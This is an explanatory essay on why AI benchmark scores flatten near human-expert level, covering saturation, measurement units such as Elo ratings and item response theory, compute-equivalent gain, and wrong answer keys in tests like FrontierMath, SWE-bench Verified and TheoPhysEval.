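# Benchmark ceilings and real returns to compute above human-expert performance

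## Why performance curves flatten: background and units

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. AI developers use benchmarks to compare systems, and often plot the scores against compute, the number of computing operations used for a system. For years, more compute has fairly reliably produced higher scores. Once systems pass the best human experts, though, many of the curves flatten, and using ten times the compute barely raises the score. Forecasters disagree about what this implies for ability, the underlying skill behind a score. Some expect ability to keep climbing steeply beyond the human range (the span from a beginner to the best expert), and others expect it to level off not far above. The answer affects how fast a takeoff, the move from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, could happen.

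A performance curve can flatten for four reasons. First, the measure may have reached its upper limit. Once the top systems all score in the high nineties on a 100-question exam, the scores don't reliably distinguish them, even if some could answer harder questions. Researchers call this saturation. Second, the task itself may have a best possible result. Two competent players of noughts and crosses draw every game, and more computing won't get either of them a better result. Third, the task and the measure may both leave room for improvement, but each doubling of compute adds less ability than the one before. Fourth, ability may keep rising while people benefit less and less from it. Most readers of a translation program won't notice when its error rate falls from one mistake in ten thousand words to one in a hundred thousand, even though this is a large improvement.

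The remedy for a flattening curve depends on the cause. A harder exam will separate systems that all scored 98% on an easy one, but noughts and crosses can't be made harder without changing the game. If added compute is improving ability less than it used to, the developer may need a better method more than a bigger budget. If users have stopped benefiting, ability may still be rising as fast as before, which matters if the same ability is useful for something else. Several of these causes can act at once, and a maximum score will flatten a curve even when ability rises steadily with compute.

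### Compute and logarithmic axes

Training compute goes into building a system. Test-time compute goes into each answer or move the finished system produces, for instance when a language model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it replies. Charts of performance against either kind of compute usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. A straight line on such a chart means that every tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain in performance, so each gain takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

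These charts are easy to misread. *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, works through a well-known case. OpenAI's o3 model scored up to 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find simple, while its predecessor o1 had reached 32%. But the most expensive o3 setting used over 1,000 times the test-time compute of the cheapest o1 setting, and it cost about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. The chart didn't show the two models at the same budget, so readers could not tell how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from higher spending.

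Scores on a test with a maximum of 100% also form an S-curve on a logarithmic axis. The curve looks roughly straight between about 20% and 80% and then flattens, whatever the system is doing. The essay therefore mainly compares systems by how much the cost of reaching the same score has fallen, since a factor of three in cost is easier to interpret than a few points of accuracy.

### Points, errors and odds

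Suppose that every tenfold rise in compute halves a system's errors, and that the system starts at 80% accuracy.

| Compute | Error | Accuracy | Gain in points | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 20% | 80% | – | 4 |
| 10× | 10% | 90% | 10 | 9 |
| 100× | 5% | 95% | 5 | 19 |
| 1,000× | 2.5% | 97.5% | 2.5 | 39 |
| 10,000× | 1.25% | 98.75% | 1.25 | 79 |

The two columns describe the same systems in different units. The last tenfold increase in compute added an eighth as many points as the first, which suggests sharply falling returns, but the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) roughly doubled with each increase.

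Which column matters depends on the use. If a company processes 10,000 invoices a day and pays someone to fix each mistake, it saves less with each improvement as daily mistakes fall from 2,000 to 1,000, 500, 250 and 125. In a job where one mistake ruins everything after it, the same improvements raise the average number of steps to the first mistake from 5 to 10, 20, 40 and 80, assuming mistakes are independent. The last improvement adds more steps than all the earlier ones together.

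"Diminishing returns" has a clear meaning only once the unit of output is fixed. Rescaling any rising score can make its curve look as steep or as flat as one likes without changing the ranking of the systems.

Developers of language models track loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) notes that in OpenAI's 2020 measurements, reducing loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times the compute. If accuracy is the reciprocal of loss, the compute needed grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. But loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely continuations that would leave a model just as uncertain. The same improvement reduces perplexity from about 400 to 20, which is proportionally more than the halving of loss but still not much for a million times the compute. The essay allows that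 financial returns could rise much faster than any of the technical metrics.

A curve published in 2026 was almost flat in one unit while the models it described improved in others. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reported the loss of the company's models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but differ little on this measure, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*; the progress between them came almost entirely from later stages of training. One of those stages is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Pretraining loss does not depend on it, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss has since started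 to fall faster, from about 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026 to 0.156 a year since February 2026, according to Cotra and Denain (2026) in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would have liked it plotted against training compute, and without that data nobody outside the company can work out how much each unit of compute reduced the loss.

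Fixing a baseline as well as a unit would make the term "diminishing returns" more precise. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a one-line entry on the essayist Gwern's blog, proposes reserving the term for results that fall short of what the known scaling laws predict.

Researchers have also tried to build a unit for ability itself. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fitted them all with one formula:

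score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores respond to the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The formula assumes that the log-odds of the score rise linearly with ability. Under that assumption, the systems in the table gain nearly the same amount of ability with each tenfold increase in compute. But the scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius, so "twice as able" is meaningless on it.

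Equal spacing on such a scale also doesn't mean equal spacing in anything else. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is a continually updated version of the same approach, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch AI launched it, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time. Linear growth on the index therefore meant roughly exponential growth in task length.

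An ability scale can rank models reliably even when the distances between them are uncertain. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a scale of this kind to estimate how quickly AI services get cheaper at constant quality. Dropping the benchmarks flagged for contamination (questions that may have leaked into training data) barely changed the ranking of models, with an agreement of 0.998 out of 1. But it changed the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a headline estimate of 0.73.

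### Elo ratings

Two-player games have no answer key and no full marks. The only evidence is who beats whom, and the Elo rating (after Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master) turns that evidence into a number. For a player rated d points above an opponent,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, a lead of 200 gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Dividing the expected score by what is left over gives 10^(d/400), so an Elo rating is really a logarithm of odds: 400 points multiply the odds by ten, and a doubling is worth about 120 points anywhere on the scale. If the test in the table were an opponent, the four improvements would be worth about 141, 130, 125 and 123 points.

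An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained programs to play two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax, and scored the same programs by average points per game and by Elo rating. They computed the ratings from imaginary matches, in which two programs played the same level and the one with more points won. Elo ratings rose by about 241 points per tenfold increase in training compute in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, so a program's expected score was roughly 80% against one trained with a tenth of the compute. A line fitted to the ratings from the smaller runs predicted the win rate at ten times the compute to within about 6 percentage points. The equivalent line for average points extrapolated poorly in Starpilot, and in Craftax it did not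 fit even the smaller runs.

With a hundred times the compute, both programs scored about 80 rating points below the line. This might be the start of a real slowdown or the result of imperfect settings for the largest runs, and two games are too few to tell which.

The earlier paper *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) illustrates the problem with raw points using StarPilot, a game that awards one point per enemy destroyed and ten for finishing the level. A player needs some skill at aiming and dodging to reach 5 or 10 points, but not much more to reach 15 or 20. The score jumps at that stage because of how the designers assigned points. Elo ratings avoid this problem, but Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a rating is relative to the other players in the pool and has no direct meaning in terms of the task.

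### Compute-equivalent gain

The sideways comparison suggests a measure that does not depend on the scale of the score. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines the compute-equivalent gain of an improvement as C′ divided by C. Here C is the compute used to train the improved system, and C′ is the estimated training compute the system would need to reach the same performance without the improvement.

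Only the third step uses the score, and only to check whether two performances are equal, so relabeling the scores doesn't change the compute-equivalent gain as long as their order is preserved. In the table, a trick that lifts the 80% system to 90% and one that lifts the 97.5% system to 98.75% both have a compute-equivalent gain of 10, although the first adds 10 percentage points and the second adds 1.25.

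The gain does not measure how much an improvement matters in practice. Those last 1.25 points could be worthless to the invoice company and decisive for the long chain of steps, but the gain is 10 in both cases. The gain also depends on the benchmark. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT, a method of training language models on human examples and preferences, gives a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. The gain can also vary with the size of the system. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats it as a function of compute because some methods help large systems more than small ones. A single multiplier then holds only at the scale where someone measured it. If no amount of compute would bring the unimproved system up to the new score, C′ does not exist and the gain is undefined.

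Compute-equivalent gain can rank methods, but it cannot show whether additional compute is yielding smaller improvements. Hilton and colleagues use a closely related measure, scoring a program by the least compute needed to train one equally good. Plotting the most efficient programs' scores against their training compute therefore gives a straight line by definition. Testing for diminishing returns requires an outside measure of output, which brings its own problems with units.

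### Human experts on these scales

None of the formulas above has a term for human ability. The Elo formula uses the difference between two ratings, and it works the same way for two beginners as for two programs that no person could beat. On a curve of ability against compute, the best human expert's level is usually just another point.

Human-level performance could still matter indirectly. A system that learned only by copying experts might well slow down near their level, and people write most tests for human test-takers. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues, however, that human performance is a useful reference point early in development but a poor target later, because systems that improve through self-play or large-scale search can pass it without imitating people.

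"Superhuman" can mean better than the average expert, the best expert, or a team of experts with good tools, and these levels can be far apart. In forecasting, "superforecaster" originally meant an individual exceptionally talented at prediction. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that recent studies often use the term for the pooled predictions of several experts. These pooled predictions are normally harder to beat because individual errors partly cancel out.

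*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, uses a different expert baseline again. It recruited 24 people with research experience in the relevant fields, had at least two of them attempt each task, and took the best attempt on each as the baseline, so no single person necessarily reached that standard on every task. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, but they had an AI model, Opus 4.8, write the code, so the baseline is partly AI-assisted.

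## Scores with a maximum and tests that run out of hard questions

A maximum score flattens a curve well before any system reaches it. The standard account of how this happens comes from educational testing, where examiners often need to compare students who sat different papers. Item response theory takes each question ("item") separately and gives the chance that a test-taker answers it correctly:

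chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − b)))

Ho and colleagues fitted the same formula to whole benchmarks, but here each question has its own slope a and its own difficulty b, the ability at which a system has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Strong systems often fail a question with a low slope and weak ones often pass it, so a correct answer is poor evidence that a system is strong.

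To apply the theory, an analyst records which systems answered which questions correctly, then finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the results. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that a question's estimated difficulty depends on both how many systems failed it and how capable those systems were.

The simplest version of the theory, the Rasch model, gives every question the same slope. It fits language models' answers poorly. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which counts a safe response as a correct answer, found that slopes varied about tenfold within each of eight benchmarks. More complex versions add a rate of lucky guesses by weak systems and a rate of slips by strong ones. After a penalty for the extra parameters, adding the guessing rate improved the fit on one of the eight benchmarks, and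 also adding the slip rate improved it on none.

### Steady ability and a flattening score

Suppose that every question on a test has difficulty 0 and slope 1, and that a system's ability rises by one unit a year.

| Year | Ability | Expected score | Gain in points | Information per question, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | – | 0.250 |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 23 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 15 | 0.105 |
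| 3 | 3 | 95% | 7 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 3 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 5 | 99% | 1 | 0.007 |

Ability grows by the same amount every year, but someone who saw only the scores would think progress had almost stopped by year 5.

The last column measures how much information one answer gives about ability. This is p(1 − p) for a slope of 1 and a²p(1 − p) for a slope of a, where p is the chance of success. When a system gets nearly everything right, another correct answer adds very little information because it was expected. At 98%, each question gives about a fourteenth of the information it gave at 50%, so measuring ability with the same precision takes about fourteen times as many questions.

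Scores at the top of a leaderboard are hard to compare. The standard error of a score, its typical chance variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n) on a test of n questions, where p is the proportion answered correctly. For a score of 98% on 200 questions, that is about 1 percentage point. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a gap has to exceed about 2.7 points to be significant at the usual 95% level. Only 2 points separate 98% from the maximum, so even a perfect 200 would not clearly beat a 196. Two systems with those scores could differ on just four questions, and if they were equally able, all four would favour the same system one time in eight.

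A longer test helps, but it has to be much longer near the top of the scale. A one-unit difference in ability reaches the significance threshold with about 32 questions in the middle of the scale (50% against 73%) and about 730 near the top (98% against 99%).

Adding harder questions is more efficient than adding more easy ones. For a system with ability 4, twenty questions of difficulty 4 carry more information than two hundred of difficulty 0. Some benchmarks still have many questions that are hard enough. In *GIM* (2026), a test with 820 questions, the strongest setup had a fitted ability of about 1.63, and many questions had difficulties above that. The fitted difficulties also tracked how much text the models processed and wrote per question, which rose roughly exponentially with difficulty.

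A test's ability to detect improvement also depends on how its questions are spread across the difficulty scale. If half the questions have difficulty 0 and half have difficulty 10, with none in between, raising ability from 3 to 7 lifts the score only from 48% to 52%. The same four-unit rise from −2 to 2 would add 38 points. Scores can therefore plateau with half the marks still available. Sun and colleagues prove more generally that if an improvement spans a difficulty range no wider than the largest gap between neighbouring questions, no amount of repeated testing is guaranteed to detect it. They found that large gaps were widespread among 25 popular benchmarks. Inserting three purpose-written questions into a benchmark reduced the combined width of its three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

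### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the benchmark appears to allow. If the scores bunch together well below that level, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new method may spread them out again. In their slides on the paper, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example of stagnation that ended this way.

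The definition doesn't depend on human performance. If several systems outscore the best experts but still differ measurably from one another, the benchmark still works. So reaching human level doesn't by itself explain why a curve flattens. If the test runs out of hard questions near that level, the curve flattens because of that shortage.

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the first and fifth scores on a leaderboard with the standard error of that gap:

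R = (first score − fifth score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the five systems are tied and falls toward 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Values of 0.7 and above count as high saturation, and 0.9 and above as very high.

The researchers reviewed 61 model reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, added widely cited benchmarks from the research literature, and ended up with 60 text-based tests. Of these, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

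That share depends heavily on how the researchers counted test questions. Test sizes in the sample ran from a few questions to hundreds of thousands, and with ordinary standard errors the largest tests would hardly ever have looked saturated. The researchers therefore replaced the number of questions with its square root. For a 200-question test on which the leader scores 98% and the fifth system 96%, counting about 14 questions gives an index of 0.91 (very high saturation), while counting all 200 gives 0.25 (low). When the researchers switched to full test sizes, the ranking of the 60 benchmarks barely changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The ranking is therefore much better supported than the figure of "nearly half".

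Age and a small number of questions were consistently associated with saturation in a joint analysis. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 43% among those less than two years old to 55% among those over five, but this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Part of the size effect comes from how the index is calculated, because more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap. The researchers suspect that age matters because developers gradually tune their systems to any fixed benchmark. General progress would produce the same pattern, since older tests were written for weaker systems.

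Several supposed safeguards made no detectable difference:

- Tests with private questions were about as saturated as public ones, but the sample had only four private tests, so this is thin evidence.
- Open-ended answers did no better than multiple choice, in a comparison of 31 tests with 28.
- Questions generated from templates fared about the same as questions written individually.
- Multilingual tests looked more durable, but they were also younger, at 33 months on average against 49 for English-only tests.

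Tests written by experts did hold up better than others of similar age.

The index uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so it cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied it to different kinds of task and found that the highly saturated mathematics tests all had nearly perfect top scores, while scores on most writing tests bunched well below the maximum. Majumdar interprets the writing results as a sign that the tasks are ambiguous in ways no system can resolve, but inconsistent grading or temporary stagnation would produce the same index value.

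Replacing saturated tests is getting expensive. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, cost about $100,000, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. The essay estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require over 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, is less worried. Burnham said on Epoch's podcast that GPQA lasted about two years, through the arrival of reasoning models, and that test budgets could grow along with AI companies' revenue. Burnham also thinks a test that is saturated on release is useful because it shows what systems can already do.

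### Joining many tests on one scale

No single test covers the whole range of ability, but tests that overlap can be placed on a common scale. Suppose system A scores 95% on an old test and 27% on a new one. If both tests have slope 1, A is three units above the difficulty of the old test and one unit below that of the new one, so the new test is four units harder. System B has taken only the new test and scored 73%, which puts it one unit above that test's difficulty. B is therefore two units above A and five units above the difficulty of the old test. On the old test, B would be expected to score 99%, only 4 points more than A.

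Ho and colleagues made such links among 38 benchmarks. They fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale the leading models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5, at 2.65. When they fitted a line with one bend to the record, the best fit put the bend in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after.

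On this scale, a tenfold increase in training compute added about 0.39 units on average within three families of Llama models, each trained with a fixed recipe. Each family had only four models, and the estimates for individual families ranged from about 0.28 to 0.46.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which works the same way, combined 41 benchmarks by mid-2026 (Epoch AI, *Overview*). It now uses a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each system instead of a single best fit. One reason for the change was to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty (Barry, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The index has no maximum. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

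The index has no maximum, but the tests used to calculate it do. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 index points. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so the same rise takes about 35 points. At these slopes, the eight-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 corresponds to an expected difference of about one percentage point on ARC-AGI (98.7% against 99.8%) and seven on WeirdML (84% against 91%). A test with a steep slope separates models well within a narrow range of ability but is almost useless for ranking models above that range.

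As the leading models approach the maximum score on old tests, their position comes to depend on a few hard ones. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, so each new generation needs tests that it partly fails. When nearly every system still scores close to zero on a new test, it is hard to tell from the results how difficult the test is, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests. Later results can correct this, which is one reason Epoch AI warns that a model's value may shift even if none of its own scores have changed. Wrong answer keys also distort the results, since a system that cannot score above 94% because of faulty questions looks like one that has stopped improving.

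Replacing tests can also change what the scale measures. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the index but 164 on the software engineering version, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. If most of the new hard tests are about mathematics, a model with Astra's profile will rise in the general ranking without having changed. Individual questions present the same difficulty. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes that models differ systematically in which questions favour them, and adds a term for the match between model and question. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions from the single number accounted for an average of 81% of the variation.

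### Equal steps are equal by assumption

The index page says that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Nothing in the test results can confirm this. To see why, replace every ability and every difficulty on the scale with its exponential. With ability written as A and difficulty as B on the new scale, the formula becomes

chance of success = A^a / (A^a + B^a)

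Every predicted score is the same as before, so the new scale fits the data equally well. But a model that gained a steady 0.55 units a year on the old scale now multiplies its ability by 1.73 each year, which makes its progress exponential. Taking the logarithm of the old scale instead of its exponential would make the same progress look like a slowdown. The spacing between models therefore depends on the formula the analyst chooses, although the results largely determine their order.

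The usual scale is a sensible convention for someone who cares about odds, because equal steps on it multiply the odds of success by the same factor, as they do with Elo ratings.

Lewis (2026) objects more broadly, in *General capability*, that deciding whether AI is improving exponentially or "hitting the wall" requires a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability, because every available measure tracks something related to capability but not identical to it, and may stretch or compress it at any point.

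The objection counts against any forecast that extends a straight line. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single number with four and adds human baselines. Human experts still lead on the axis it calls fluid intelligence, and a linear trend projects that AI will overtake the top groups in 2027 and 2028. Other scales that fit the data equally well would give different dates, because a straight line on one scale is curved on another.

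Some comparisons hold under any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order. If one company's models took a year to get from one level to another and a rival's took two, the first company was faster over that range on every such scale. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist splits the index by company and finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If the speedup came only from a scale stretched above a certain level, every company's line would bend on reaching that level. Anthropic's models showed no bend in 2024, so stretching alone is an unlikely explanation, although nostalgebraist calls the data sparse and noisy.

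Agreement between separately built measures also helps, within limits. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It did not find one on WeirdML, which had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Developers can check answers automatically in programming and mathematics, and so train models hardest there, which means the speed-up may be real in those fields but weaker elsewhere.

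### Looking for a slowdown in the shape of the curve

The way a benchmark's score approaches its maximum might reveal whether progress is slowing. The time each task takes a person serves as a measure of its difficulty. If these times are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and the length of task a system can handle doubles at regular intervals, the score follows an S-curve over time that is symmetric around 50%. The climb from 50% to 84% then takes as long as the climb from 16% to 50%. If progress slows partway, the upper half of the curve takes longer. An analyst could fit a curve to the lower half and check whether later scores rise as quickly as it predicts.

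For example, suppose the median task takes one hour, with 16% of tasks under 15 minutes and 84% under four hours. If a system can do every task up to a certain length, and that length doubles every six months, its score rises from 16% to 50% in one year and to 84% in the next. If the doubling time lengthens to nine months after the first year, the score reaches only 75% by the end of the second, nine points lower than it would have been without the slowdown.

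Other causes can produce nearly the same shortfall. If a tenth of the tasks are faulty and nobody can pass them, a system whose progress never slowed will score 76% on that date. The faulty tasks also lower the two earlier scores, from 16% to 14% and from 50% to 45%, but on a 200-task test both differences are within the margin of error. An analyst who picks whichever ceiling best fits the scores often can't tell a low ceiling from slower progress.

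The bell curve is also an assumption. If the designers included unusually many very long tasks, the upper half of the curve will stretch out even when progress is steady. The gaps that Sun and colleagues found would create pauses and jumps. Their study compares each benchmark with an even spread of difficulties, so it doesn't test for a log-normal distribution, but it does show how irregular the difficulties of real tests are. The symmetry also holds only if steady progress means regular doublings of task length, which is the equal-steps assumption in a different unit.

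Pooling many benchmarks would reduce random noise, but not errors the benchmarks share, such as a habit of adding a few extremely hard tasks to make a test last. Even with pooled data, changes of pace are hard to detect. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress on the joined scale, their method for detecting accelerations wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. The shape of a single benchmark's curve near its maximum is much weaker evidence, and is better treated as a reason to look for faulty questions and harder tests than as a measurement of progress.

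## Wrong answer keys and the limits of expert grading

Most benchmarks grade a system by comparing its answers with a key, and the people who write keys make mistakes. Researchers call these mistakes, along with answers that experts dispute, label noise. Label noise matters little when systems score 60%, but when they score close to 100%, it can account for most of their recorded failures.

Suppose that 5% of a test's keys are wrong and that the faulty questions are no harder than the others. A correct answer fails on every wrong key, and a system's own mistakes never match one. Then

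score = 0.95 × true accuracy

| True accuracy | Score | True error rate | Recorded error rate | Share of recorded failures due to the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 91.2% | 4% | 8.8% | 57% |
| 99% | 94.05% | 1% | 5.95% | 84% |
| 100% | 95% | 0% | 5% | 100% |

A system that answers 99% of questions correctly makes a quarter as many mistakes as one that answers 96% correctly. But if 5% of the answer key is wrong, their recorded error rates differ by a factor of only about 1.5. A perfect system would score 95%, so scores level off there even if extra compute keeps adding ability.

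Anyone who knew the exact share of wrong keys could find the true accuracy by dividing the score by the share of correct keys. In practice the share is an estimate, and a small error in it can greatly change the calculated error rate. If 4% of the keys were wrong instead of 5%, a score of 94.05% would mean a true error rate of about 2%, twice the figure in the table.

A system's mistake sometimes matches a wrong answer in the key. On four-option questions, chance matches would add less than a tenth of a point to the 96% system's score. Shared misconceptions matter more, because a weaker system that has learned the same textbook error as the question writer earns a mark that a better system loses.

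Memorising wrong answer keys can reverse the ranking of systems. If 5% of the keys are wrong and a system reproduces a share m of them, its score is 0.95 × true accuracy + 0.05 × m. A system with 96% true accuracy that has learned all the wrong keys scores 96.2%, more than the 95% scored by a perfect system that has never seen them. It needs to have learned only 57% of them to match a system with 99% true accuracy that has learned none.

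A score above the noise ceiling therefore suggests that answers have leaked into training, but doesn't prove it, because the ceiling itself is uncertain. An audit that finds 5% wrong keys in a random sample of 200 questions has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, and a system that never saw the answers may still give the expected one on an ambiguous question. Checking the faulty questions separately is more informative. A strong system that works out its own answers should rarely match a wrong key, so one that does so most of the time has probably seen the key in training.

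### What audits have found

Error rates of several percent were common in older benchmarks. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten datasets and had people review them. They estimated that at least 6% of the validation labels were wrong in ImageNet, the standard test of image recognition. Gema and colleagues (2024) rechecked by hand a sample of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.5% of questions overall and 57% of virology questions contained errors. They released the rechecked questions as a separate test.

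Harder tests can have more errors in their answer keys. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very difficult questions written by experts. In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory, estimated that 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published evidence. The exam's makers later put the error rate in that area closer to 18%.

The exam's makers accepted only questions that leading models had failed, which probably increased the share of wrong keys. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys and that models can answer 80% of the sound ones. Discarding every question where a model's answer matches the key removes four-fifths of the sound questions and almost none of the faulty ones. About 21% of the remaining questions then have wrong keys.

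FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days, had errors on a similar scale. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI released a new version, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. If a third of the old problems really did reject correct answers, no system giving correct answers could have scored much above 67%. OpenAI has since reported in *GPT-6 Astra* a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part, which amounts to about one failure among the 43 problems left in that tier.

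Faulty problems can also change the ranking of models. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two problems on which GPT-5.2 Pro had wrongly lost two marks and GPT-5 Pro one, when each problem was worth about two percentage points. Epoch AI also checked for leaked answers by comparing results on problems the developer could see with results on problems held back from it. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the visible problems and 50% of the held-back ones, so there was no sign that it had memorised the visible set.

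Software benchmarks use tests in place of a written key. In SWE-bench Verified, a system changes existing programs, and tests then check the result. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an earlier set in which some tasks were impossible. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI re-examined the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the total. OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of those tasks had tests that rejected working solutions.

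Tasks with faulty tests make up at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution, the ceiling was at most 83.6%, and the best systems' success rate on the sound tasks rose from 89.6% to 96.8%. Their failures on sound tasks fell by about 70%, although total recorded failures fell by only a quarter. On this calculation, progress was much faster than it appeared from the flattening curve.

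However, some of the gain may have come from memorisation. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated. If a badly written test requires a specific function name, a model that has memorised the name can pass where a better programmer fails. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since audited that set too, using software that searches the tasks and failed attempts for signs of a faulty test.

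### Systems that outperform the people who write the key

An audit works if the auditors can recognise the right answer. This becomes harder when the system is better than they are.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. Unlike *Humanity's Last Exam*, it does not exclude problems that AI can solve. It also converts the answers to numbers, so that no AI judge has to decide whether two formulas are equivalent.

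GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to score in the high 80s. In a post quoted in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026), Suvrat Raju, one of the physicists behind the test, wrote that the models repeatedly flagged some of the experts' answers as wrong, and that when the experts rechecked their work, they found subtle errors deep in the calculations. With the corrected key, Astra scored 49 out of 50. This implies that roughly five of the 50 original answers were wrong, which made Astra's error rate look about six times as high as it was.

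The experts' own recalculations settled the disputes, and Astra's answers only showed them where to look, so Tabarrok goes a little too far in concluding that the AI's answers had become the ground truth for testing the experts. Rechecking only the apparent failures is also biased, because it can raise the leading system's score but not lower it. If Astra and an expert made the same mistake, nobody had a reason to look for it.

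The physicists could follow the better calculation once they had found the faulty step, but many kinds of expert judgement have no such step to recheck. When a system disagrees with experts about which research proposal is more promising, it scores as wrong against the experts' answer key, whether its judgement is better or worse than theirs.

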